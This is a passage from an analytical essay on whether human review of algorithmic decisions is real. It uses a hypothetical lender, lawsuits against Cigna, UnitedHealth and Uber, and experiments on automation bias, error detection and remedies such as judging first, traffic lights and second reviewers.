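| The lender may not use a protected trait, even through a proxy | Compare refusal rates between groups | Whether this gap in earnings stands for parental leave |

The physiotherapist's case falls in the last row. A proxy is data that stands in for a trait the lender may not use. The lender may have removed parental leave from the model's inputs, but the gaps in earnings remain, and leave explains many of them. Some gaps come from unemployment, which does affect repayment, so the lender has some reason to count them. Software can show that the model recommends refusal more often for women than for men, but it can't settle whether that reason is good enough.

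The lender can turn some of these questions into rules over time. After reviewers have found that parental leave explains a number of gaps, the lender could add a question about it to the application form and have the software ignore those months. But if the form offers only "maternity leave", an adoptive father's gap will still count against him, and reviewers may have stopped looking for such cases. Punzi and colleagues' checklist for the AI Act's requirements consists largely of questions meant to make developers think, and a program couldn't answer most questions of that kind.

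### What the reviewer can do

The reviewer can accept or override the recommendation, ask for more documents, refer the file to a specialist or, if she has the authority, hold all similar files. In this case she opens the employer's letter and sees that the dates of the leave match the gap. She checks that the physiotherapist's normal salary would support the loan and approves the loan. She also reports the problem to the team that maintains the model.

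If the lender also wants its reviewers to check fairness, it first has to define fairness and decide how to measure it, as IAPP advises.

If a reviewer can accept the AI's decision with one click but needs a written justification and a manager's signature to override it, she has an incentive to accept when she is busy. The lender could ask for a short reason whether she accepts or overrides.

### Two records of one review

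Here are two records that the lender might keep for the physiotherapist's file. In the left column, the reviewer accepted the refusal.

| | Record that proves little | Record that supports a claim of real review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and time | J. Smit, 14:02 | J. Smit, opened 13:46, decided 14:02 |
| State of the system | Blank | Model version 3.2, lending rules of 1 September, score 41 against a cut-off of 50 |
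| Documents opened | Blank | Bank statements, employer's letter |
| Legal question | "Compliant" | Was the gap from March to August protected leave? |
| Finding | "Agree with model" | Leave dates in the employer's letter match the gap |
| Decision | Refuse | Override and approve |
| Follow-up | None | Asked the model team to find similar files |

Knight claims that most health plans can produce a record with a name and a time, but that far fewer can show the exact data, rules and recommendation that existed when the reviewer decided. These details matter if, for example, a loan applicant complains in March about a refusal from October. If the lender has updated its model twice since then and kept no copy of the old version, it can only rerun the application on a model that didn't make the original recommendation.

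The right column isn't conclusive either, because a reviewer can open a letter without reading it and an AI system can write a plausible reason for her. The most useful entry is the match between the dates, because an auditor can check it by opening the same letter.

It is harder for a reviewer to show that she really reviewed a decision when she agrees with the model. If another applicant's gap came from unemployment, for example, she could write that she looked for protected leave and found a notice of dismissal instead. The auditor can verify that, unlike a note that only says "agree with model".

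### How the applicant can contest the result

If the reviewer misses the employer's letter, the lender sends the refusal and the physiotherapist has to find the mistake herself. She would see it at once if the refusal gave the reason as "no salary between March and August" rather than the vague "irregular earnings". Punzi and colleagues note that the AI Act gives a right to a meaningful explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system. The lender's letter should also explain how to object, what evidence to send and by when.

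A different reviewer should then reopen the file, with the first record in front of her and the power to reverse the decision. If she reverses it, the lender should look for other applicants with the same kind of gap, since many people with a good case never complain.

### What an auditor can measure

Besides individual records, an auditor will want figures for the whole review. The easiest to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, but it doesn't show whether they changed the right ones. If the lender's reviewers saw every file, they would override 5% whether they made no mistakes or changed one file in twenty at random. Reviewers who chose at random would correct about 25 of the 500 wrong recommendations and make about 475 correct ones wrong. Their detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations they correct, would be 5% instead of 100%.

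A low override rate can mean that the model is very good or that reviewers have stopped reading the files. The rate is more useful to an auditor when it changes suddenly, or when one reviewer's rate differs sharply from that of colleagues who handle the same mix of files.

Time per case has similar problems. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of nine files and 55 and a half minutes on a tenth averages six minutes per file, and that split might reflect sensible priorities or neglect of the nine. Recorded time can also include breaks if the file stays open. Very short times are more informative, since nobody can read three months of bank statements in two seconds, though two seconds may be enough to confirm that a document is missing.

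To measure agreement, the auditor gives the same files to two reviewers who don't know each other's decisions. Raw agreement can look impressive for no good reason. If each reviewer independently overrides a random 5% of files, they will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

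In this example, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.905, so kappa is zero. A high kappa would show that the reviewers are consistent, but they might both miss the same errors, especially if they see the model's recommendation before deciding. A low kappa could mean that the reviewers were careless or that the legal question is one on which careful people disagree.

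The auditor can measure detection more directly by planting files whose recommendations she knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers correct. If they correct 60 out of 100, the estimated detection rate is 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. At that rate, about 200 of the month's 500 real errors would get through. She must also include files with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who overrode everything would otherwise score 100%. She has to remove the planted files before the lender acts on them.

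Auditors can only plant errors they have thought of, though, and obvious ones will make the reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers may also take more care if they suspect a test. Fully re-examining randomly chosen files avoids these problems, but it is expensive. A sample of 400 files would contain only about 20 wrong recommendations, too few for a precise estimate. I'm inclined to trust planted errors most for detecting a decline in reviewers' performance over time, since the auditor can repeat the same test.

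### Cigna's PxDx

Court disputes over nominal review have so far involved cruder evidence. The US health insurer Cigna used a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to find claims whose diagnosis codes or other details didn't meet its coverage policies, then sent them to its doctors for sign-off. According to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), patients cite reporting by the news organisation ProPublica that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

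Both sides set out their positions in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The patients allege that doctors rubber-stamped denials in batches, although Cigna had told members that physicians would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and that the process also sped up approvals.

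The disagreement is partly about whether the decision needed a doctor's judgement. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, software can compare the codes and a doctor adds little. But if medical necessity depends on the individual patient, comparing codes isn't enough, and 1.2 seconds would be far too short for a review. The patients argue that California law requires a licensed physician to determine medical necessity.

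In March 2025 the federal court dismissed the patients' claim for benefits under their plans but let their claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one patient, leaving two named plaintiffs. Twelve days later, a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October 2026 for the patients' request to represent a wider class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. It hasn't yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

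### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility. A tool called nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing her with similar earlier patients. *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, summarises the patients' allegations that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss staff who departed from it. The patients also allege that appeals reverse more than 90% of claim denials, and that more than 80% of preauthorisation denials are reversed. UnitedHealth denies the allegations.

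The reversal figure doesn't establish the tool's error rate, although InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* quotes the patients as saying that it has "a 90% error rate". If an insurer denied 1,000 claims, ten patients appealed and nine won, the reversal rate would be 90%, but nobody would know how many of the other 990 denials were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

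UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a procedure in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. When coordinators can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides without relying on the nH Predict tool. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set the dates when they review whether a patient still needs care.

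If this account is accurate, doctors make every denial. The tool could still affect the outcome, because an earlier review date means someone considers sooner whether care should stop. UnitedHealth says the coordinator uses her own clinical judgement to set the dates, but the patients dispute that staff have this freedom.

The patients also allege that they could not effectively contest denials through Medicare's four levels of appeal. They say UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got near the end, so that hardly anyone could obtain a final decision to take to court. At this stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and he let the patients sue without finishing their appeals. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

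The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) shows what evidence may settle this. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about staff training, incentives and discipline, the purpose of nH Predict, and the work of its internal AI Review Board, but not the tool's source code. The order also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company that manages the care. UnitedHealth began using both in 2019, so the increase can't show how much the tool contributed.

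The district court gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to seek class status and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). On 1 September, a judge moved one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to the others, so these dates may slip (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that the decisions weren't solely automated because employees had examined the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber hadn't shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. In a related case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to be more open about automated deductions from drivers' earnings and about the profiles it kept on them, including a fraud probability score.

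The drivers won, but in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not fully complied with the ruling for two drivers and set the penalties at €584,000.

The Dutch court expected Uber to show that its review was real, whereas the American patients have to build their case from the insurers' internal documents. Cigna alone has produced nearly 2.1 million pages. A lender that expects courts to take the Dutch approach has a strong reason to keep the fuller kind of record from the start.

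### Who takes the blame

When a review fails, the reviewer's name is often the only one on the file. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist M.C. Elish argued that blaming the nearest human operator can protect an organisation and its technology. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish pointed to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice in manual flying and then handed them control in an emergency.

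In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise the claims organisations make before anything goes wrong. They define humanwashing, by analogy with "greenwashing", as language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a human without explaining what she does. They think the loop metaphor fits a robot whose sensors and motors form a circuit with its controller, or a model that learns from feedback. Most deployed decision systems have no such loop. They advise readers to ask whether the person is helping to train the system or to make decisions, what effect she is claimed to have, and what evidence supports that claim. If she has no evident effect on decisions, they would suspect humanwashing.

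Their paper doesn't measure how common such claims are, and they haven't yet carried out the surveys and workplace studies they propose. The test may also be too harsh on an organisation that has just introduced a review and has no results yet. But it's reasonable to ask for evidence, and the lender could produce some by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

There is still a good case for making a named person responsible. That person has a reason to take care, and the physiotherapist needs someone who can answer her questions and change the decision. If responsibility belongs only to "the process", the reviewer can blame the model, its developers can blame the data, and the manager can blame the reviewer.

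Elish's argument is compatible with this, as long as people are held responsible for what they control. The lender could name the reviewer as responsible for the individual decision, and a senior manager as responsible for the staffing, the review screen and the model's known faults. A mistake would then be largely the reviewer's if she had 18 minutes and never opened the employer's letter, but largely the manager's if he gave her 36 seconds.

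## How well reviewers catch wrong outputs, and what improves it

Reviewers reduce errors when they correct wrong outputs and add errors when they override right ones. An organisation has to count both to know whether its review reduces errors overall.

### When review lowers the error rate

Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, and d the reviewer's detection rate. The false-override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones. After review, the remaining errors are the ones she missed plus the ones she made:

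final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The hypothetical lender's model is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, so e is 5%. Suppose the reviewers have a detection rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 2%. They fix 200 of the 500 errors, but they also override 2% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which creates 190 new errors. The lender pays for 1,000 hours of review, and the number of errors falls from 500 to 490.

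Review helps only if the final error rate is below e:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f < e

Subtracting e from both sides and rearranging gives (1 − e)f < ed. Dividing by ef then gives the condition:

d/f > (1 − e)/e

For the lender, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so its reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to make a right one wrong. They correct 40% of wrong recommendations and make 2% of right ones wrong, a ratio of 20, which is just above the threshold.

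A better model makes the condition harder to meet, because it leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. The last column shows how often a reviewer who catches 40% of errors can override correct outputs and still meet the condition.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | d/f must exceed | Limit on f if d is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
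| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

Suppose the lender retrains its model and cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, while the reviewers work exactly as before. Their review barely reduced the number of errors before the retraining. Now they fix 40 of the model's 100 errors but introduce 198 new ones, which leaves 258, more than twice as many as there would be without review.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious won't necessarily help either. If the original team became stricter, and its detection rate rose to 60% but its false-override rate rose to 6%, it would miss 200 errors and create 570, leaving the lender with 770. A test that counted only detected errors would still show an improvement.

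The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a false override, review reduces total harm when d/f exceeds (1 − e)/(ke). If k is 5, the lender's threshold falls from 19 to 3.8. A hospital might reasonably use a high k for missed tumours. At the lender, people will disagree about k because a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant most and a bad loan hurts the lender.

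### How many errors reviewers miss

In 2022, before today's language models, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people were mostly unable to carry out the prescribed oversight, and that the policies therefore lent legitimacy to flawed systems. Experiments since then have measured the problem.

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI-written drafts. Four drafts contained errors, and at least 13 physicians missed each one, a detection rate of at most 35%. Medical Economics, a trade publication, reports that 75% of the physicians still believed the drafts were safe to use. It also quotes the researchers' suggestion that physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the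 drafts were fine.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues allows a rough estimate of d and f. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong, and the false-override rate, f, is the share of incorrect ratings when it was right.

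| Radiologists | Detection rate | False-override rate | d/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 1.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 1.3 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 |

With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, d/f has to exceed 2.3 for review to improve accuracy, and only the very experienced radiologists exceeded it. On these figures, they would be right about 71% of the time and the inexperienced radiologists about 62%, compared with 70% for the suggestions alone. The false-override rates may look worse than they are, because a scale with several steps leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than a choice between approving and refusing a loan.

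Errors were also far more common in both experiments than at the lender, where only one recommendation in 20 is wrong. If reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare, they could catch an even smaller share of errors at work. But participants risk nothing by missing an error in an experiment, so they may be less careful than they would be with a real patient.

### Wrong advice from a machine and from a colleague

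None of this shows that people are more likely to accept a mistake from a machine than from another person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether they are by giving 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. Each teacher was told, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. It was too harsh in half the cases, where the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other half, where the work deserved 2. A checklist told the teachers which of the five answers were right, so they could work out the correct mark.

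When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI system ended up an average of 1.59 points from the correct mark, compared with 1.39 points for those who thought it came from a colleague. Adjusted for differences between the teachers, the estimated increase in error from the AI label was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

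For anyone designing a review, the 1.39 points matter more than the 22%. Even when teachers had a checklist and the mark was attributed to a human colleague, they corrected only part of a three-point error. Most of the error that remained under the AI label would probably have remained without it. Lenient marks ended up even further off, at 1.8 to 1.9 points from the correct mark under either label. People seem to stay close to the number they start from, and the AI label adds to this when the number is harsh.

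It is less clear why harshness should matter. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect to teachers' views of the grader's ability, and suggest that people read a strict mark as a sign of competence. But teachers answered the questions about ability after they had chosen their marks, so some may have been justifying those choices. Teachers also rated the AI grader as less able than the human one even in the harsh case, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If the asymmetry carries over to lending, it would hurt applicants, because the harsh errors there are wrongful refusals.

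A different kind of experiment found a larger effect among doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. Half received unmodified advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unmodified advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for the group with flawed advice and 90.5% for the other group.

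Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research for doctors. The scores also average over all six cases, so if the flawed advice did harm only on the three cases that contained errors, the harm on those three was about twice the average.

According to a published objection, the trial measured the effect of misinformation rather than automation bias. The objection has merit. One group got good advice and the other got some bad advice, so the difference between them reflects both the loss of helpful advice and the harm from wrong advice. The trial had no group without advice, which would have helped separate these effects. It also had no group that received the same wrong advice from a human consultant, and physicians might have believed a respected colleague just as readily.

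A doctor who accepts a machine's output unchecked shows automation bias even if she would have trusted a colleague equally. Either way, a hospital can expect its doctors to often miss a language model's mistakes. The reason they miss them matters more when the hospital chooses a remedy. It might try to change doctors' attitude to machines if they erred out of deference, but it would do better to give them another source to check against if convincing false information misled them. The Greek experiment isolated the effect of the machine label and found it modest, which makes convincing false information seem a more important cause than the term "automation bias" suggests.

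### Effort, attitude and pay

The review procedure can also discourage corrections. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the US to check carbon dioxide figures taken from tables in company reports. Each participant saw ten suggested figures that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers randomly varied whether participants who flagged an error also had to supply the right figure, whether good performance earned a bonus, and whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong.

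Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they disagreed with the system accepted more of its wrong suggestions. The extra work was small, but they could avoid it by accepting. This supports asking the lender's reviewers for a short reason whether they accept or override, although that takes extra time on the 95% of files where the model is right. The bonus had no consistent effect.

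Participants' attitudes to AI and automation, surveyed a week before the task, predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including age and other demographic traits. The sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they didn't lose their advantage by overriding good suggestions. Goulas and colleagues found something similar among teachers, since the effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among those who were confident with technology. They advise caution about comparing such subgroups because the estimates are imprecise.

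Beck and colleagues measured reviewers' attitudes but didn't assign them, so their experiment doesn't establish that the lender should hire sceptics or make its present reviewers more sceptical. Sceptical people may differ in other ways, such as being more careful in general, and the experiment doesn't show whether a lecture on AI's failings would turn a trusting reviewer into a good one. The task, copying figures from a table, was also simpler than judging a loan application.

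### When the recommendation discriminates

Some wrong outputs are accurate predictions that the law forbids using. In a study at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could keep or repay borrowed money. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done many sums or repaid a lot.

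About a third of the professionals chose without recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored both traits. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

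The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic model. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians to prefer Italians, and reviewers who can override a fair recommendation can reintroduce their own preferences.

The professionals hardly deferred to the machine. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that overseers followed the advice in 55% of cases. Picking at random between the two applicants would match the advice half the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), a team within the Commission, described the overseers as having largely ignored the advice. So a group of reviewers can show little automation bias and still let discrimination through, and the lender couldn't rule out discrimination by looking at how often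 its reviewers disagree with the model.

The experiment doesn't provide a detection rate, because there was no single correct choice for each pair. The stakes were also small, with professionals earning about five euros on average. The generic models were more accurate (92% against 85% in banking), so participants who wanted to maximise their earnings had some reason to follow them, as real lenders do. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override.

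The warning is relevant to the AI Act's requirement that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Participants knew what was wrong with the generic model, but that wasn't enough to prevent discrimination. The warning may still have had some effect, which the study couldn't measure because every user of the generic model received it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The most intuitive remedy is to have the reviewer form her own judgment before she sees the machine's recommendation. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, because it forces her to think about the case. The lender could easily do this by hiding the score until she has entered a provisional decision.

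Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the idea on 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. One group saw the AI's answer before hearing the sound. The other group listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The participants had read that the system was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its answers so that 90% were correct in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that, and none in the last ten. The pictures shown with the last ten sounds also came from different recordings, as an extra sign of malfunction.

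Participants' accuracy fell along with the system's, from 81% to 58%. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there directly measures how often participants caught errors. Participants who saw the AI's answer first got 65% right, compared with 52% for those who made their own judgment first, the opposite of what the researchers predicted.

That gap is uncertain because each group had only 24 people. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points, so judging first may have done no harm, but the last block shows no sign that it helped.

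Forming an independent opinion doesn't help if a reviewer then gives it up, as the group that judged first shows. Their unaided accuracy held steady through all four blocks, so they could still tell a normal heart from an abnormal one by ear. But their confidence in their own answers fell, and it fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. Only six of the 48 reported noticing the decline without being asked about changes.

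Even in the first block, the system was right 90% of the time, but the participants who used it were right only 81% of the time. By the formula above, they must have overridden between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many of its wrong answers they caught. The researchers propose two standards for oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard when the system was good and the second when it was bad.

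*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgment. Deference was particularly strong when an explanation came first.

In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 clinicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 customized for collaborative diagnosis. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they gave their own analysis before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who gave their own first.

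These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate how much people defer to the machine from how accurate they are. Columbia's researchers found that seeing the machine's answer first can make people follow it more, but whether that makes them more accurate depends on how good the machine's answers are. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, following the AI was mostly a good idea, because the AI alone did at least as well as the clinicians using it and nobody had planted errors in its advice. In the heart-sound trial, following the machine became a bad idea, so judging first should have improved accuracy if it made people more independent, but it apparently didn't make them independent enough.

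In the clinicians' trial, when the clinician went first, the AI system received her answer along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list contained all three of her initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where she went first, but in only 3% of the cases where the AI went first. The researchers suspect that the AI anchored on her input. A reviewer who gets her own opinion back from a language model may take it for confirmation. The lender can avoid this by producing the model's score before the reviewer starts and not giving the model her provisional decision.

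Judging first also added about a minute and a half per case among clinicians who followed the instructions in the trial, a quarter of the six minutes the lender allows. I would still have reviewers do it on a random sample of files, because their provisional decisions would show how well they perform without the model. The lender could then check whether they change right answers to wrong ones after seeing the score.

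### Nudges and warning lights

A nudge changes how people see a choice but leaves them free to choose. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a trial of 72 physicians who had received AI training. Each physician worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

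In an experiment, physicians who saw information about ChatGPT's accuracy alongside its recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The first group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings and traffic lights by averaging over three other language models from different families.

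This is the most encouraging result among the remedies, but "nudge" is too weak a word for the intervention. A traffic light based on three other models gives the physician new evidence about the case, much as a second opinion would. The trial tested the light and the general accuracy figure together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the benefit. If most of the benefit came from the light, that would support the view that reviewers need something to check against more than they need reminders about bias.

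A red light would also be less reliable at the lender, because errors there are rarer. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong, about 89% of red lights would be correct. At the lender, the light would turn red for 400 wrong recommendations and 950 right ones, so only about 30% of red lights would be correct. If most red lights were false alarms, reviewers might start to ignore them. The light would also stay green whenever the other models made the same mistake.

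### Explanations and training

An explanation can help a reviewer by giving her specific claims to check, such as a claim that there is a gap in salary, which the file may explain. In written radiology cases, physicians have corrected more of a language model's errors when the model gave the reasoning for its diagnosis.

But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians tended to use explanations to check their own thinking, whereas laypeople and less experienced clinicians were more likely to adopt the explanation's reasoning as their own. Even physicians deferred strongly when they saw the explanation before making their own judgment. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals saw how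 each of an applicant's characteristics, including gender, affected the recommendation, and the discrimination persisted. Every participant with an AI system saw these explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without them.

The evidence on training is weaker still. All 44 physicians in the 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Wrong advice still made their performance considerably worse. The course didn't prevent this, but it may have reduced the effect; the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for medical students, notes that few studies have evaluated training against automation bias at that stage.

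General warnings seem unlikely to be enough. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek grading experiment, argues in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that teachers need to see how and when their judgment goes wrong. Her team is developing a training programme along those lines. A lender could apply this by showing reviewers ten real refusals in which a colleague missed protected leave. It would be sensible to add ten in which a colleague wrongly overrode the model, because otherwise the course may just teach people to override more.

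EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. That requires the organisation to know which decisions were wrong. A lender eventually learns which of its approved loans went bad, but it rarely finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### A second reviewer

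The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on how the two opinions are combined. Suppose two of the lender's reviewers each have a detection rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 2%, and make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-override rate | Errors left, from 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 2% | 490 |
| Either of two can override | 64% | 4% | 556 |
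| Both must agree to override | 16% | 0.04% | 424 |

If either reviewer alone can override the AI, the two catch more errors than one reviewer would, but the lender ends up worse off than with one reviewer or none. If both must agree to an override, they miss most of the errors but make almost no new ones. Requiring agreement also adds little work, because the second reviewer only has to open the 390 files that the first wants to override, which would take 39 hours at the usual pace. With more time per file, the second reviewer might do better than in the table. If she confirmed 80% of the good overrides and let through 10% of the bad ones, 359 errors would remain.

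This ranking can reverse when some errors do more harm than others. The AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification lets either person reject a match, which stops more false matches but also loses more true ones. That tradeoff makes sense if the police would otherwise detain an innocent person.

The assumption that reviewers err independently is doubtful. Two reviewers who read the same recommendation and the same misleading reason are likely to make the same mistake. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people's errors are more systematic and less random when they start from a machine's suggestions than when they start from scratch. The lender could reduce this overlap by hiding the recommendation from the second reviewer. It should also hide the first reviewer's decision, particularly if she is senior.

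A pilot at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, suggests that a second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed. An AI tool drafted summaries of hospital stays for 100 admissions, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of these drafts than of summaries written by physicians. Senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. The junior doctors may have trusted polished text too readily. The pilot doesn't show how many errors the senior doctors missed.

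### Planted errors as practice

Auditors can plant errors to measure how well reviewers detect them, and this might also improve detection. Airport security services already use software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. This gives screeners who would otherwise almost never see a weapon regular practice, and they learn immediately whether they missed one. The lender's reviewers, by contrast, usually don't find out when a recommendation was wrong.

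If the lender added 500 files with planted errors to the month's 10,000, nearly one file in ten would contain a wrong recommendation instead of one in 20, and the review would take 50 more hours. Immediate feedback on the planted files would also show reviewers which kinds of mistake they tend to miss. Reviewers should know that some files are tests, though not which ones. If they discovered a secret programme, it would damage trust between them and their managers.

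Practice with planted errors could make reviewers more suspicious without making them more accurate. If it raised the detection rate from 40% to 50% but also raised the false-override rate from 2% to 3%, the lender would miss 250 real errors and create 285 new ones, for a total of 535, up from 490.

The lender would struggle to detect the change with a small test. Among 100 correct files, it would expect two false overrides before the programme and three after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. To measure a false-override rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, it would need about 3,000 correct files. It has plenty of such files, but someone has to re-examine each one thoroughly enough to know that the model was right.

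## When human experts know something the model does not

In most of the experiments above, the reviewers looked for mistakes in material that the model had also seen. An expert may also know something the model does not, like the loan officer who knew that a flood had closed the plumber's workshop. For that knowledge to improve decisions, she has to notice which files it affects and weigh it correctly against the model's score.

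### Where an expert's advantage comes from

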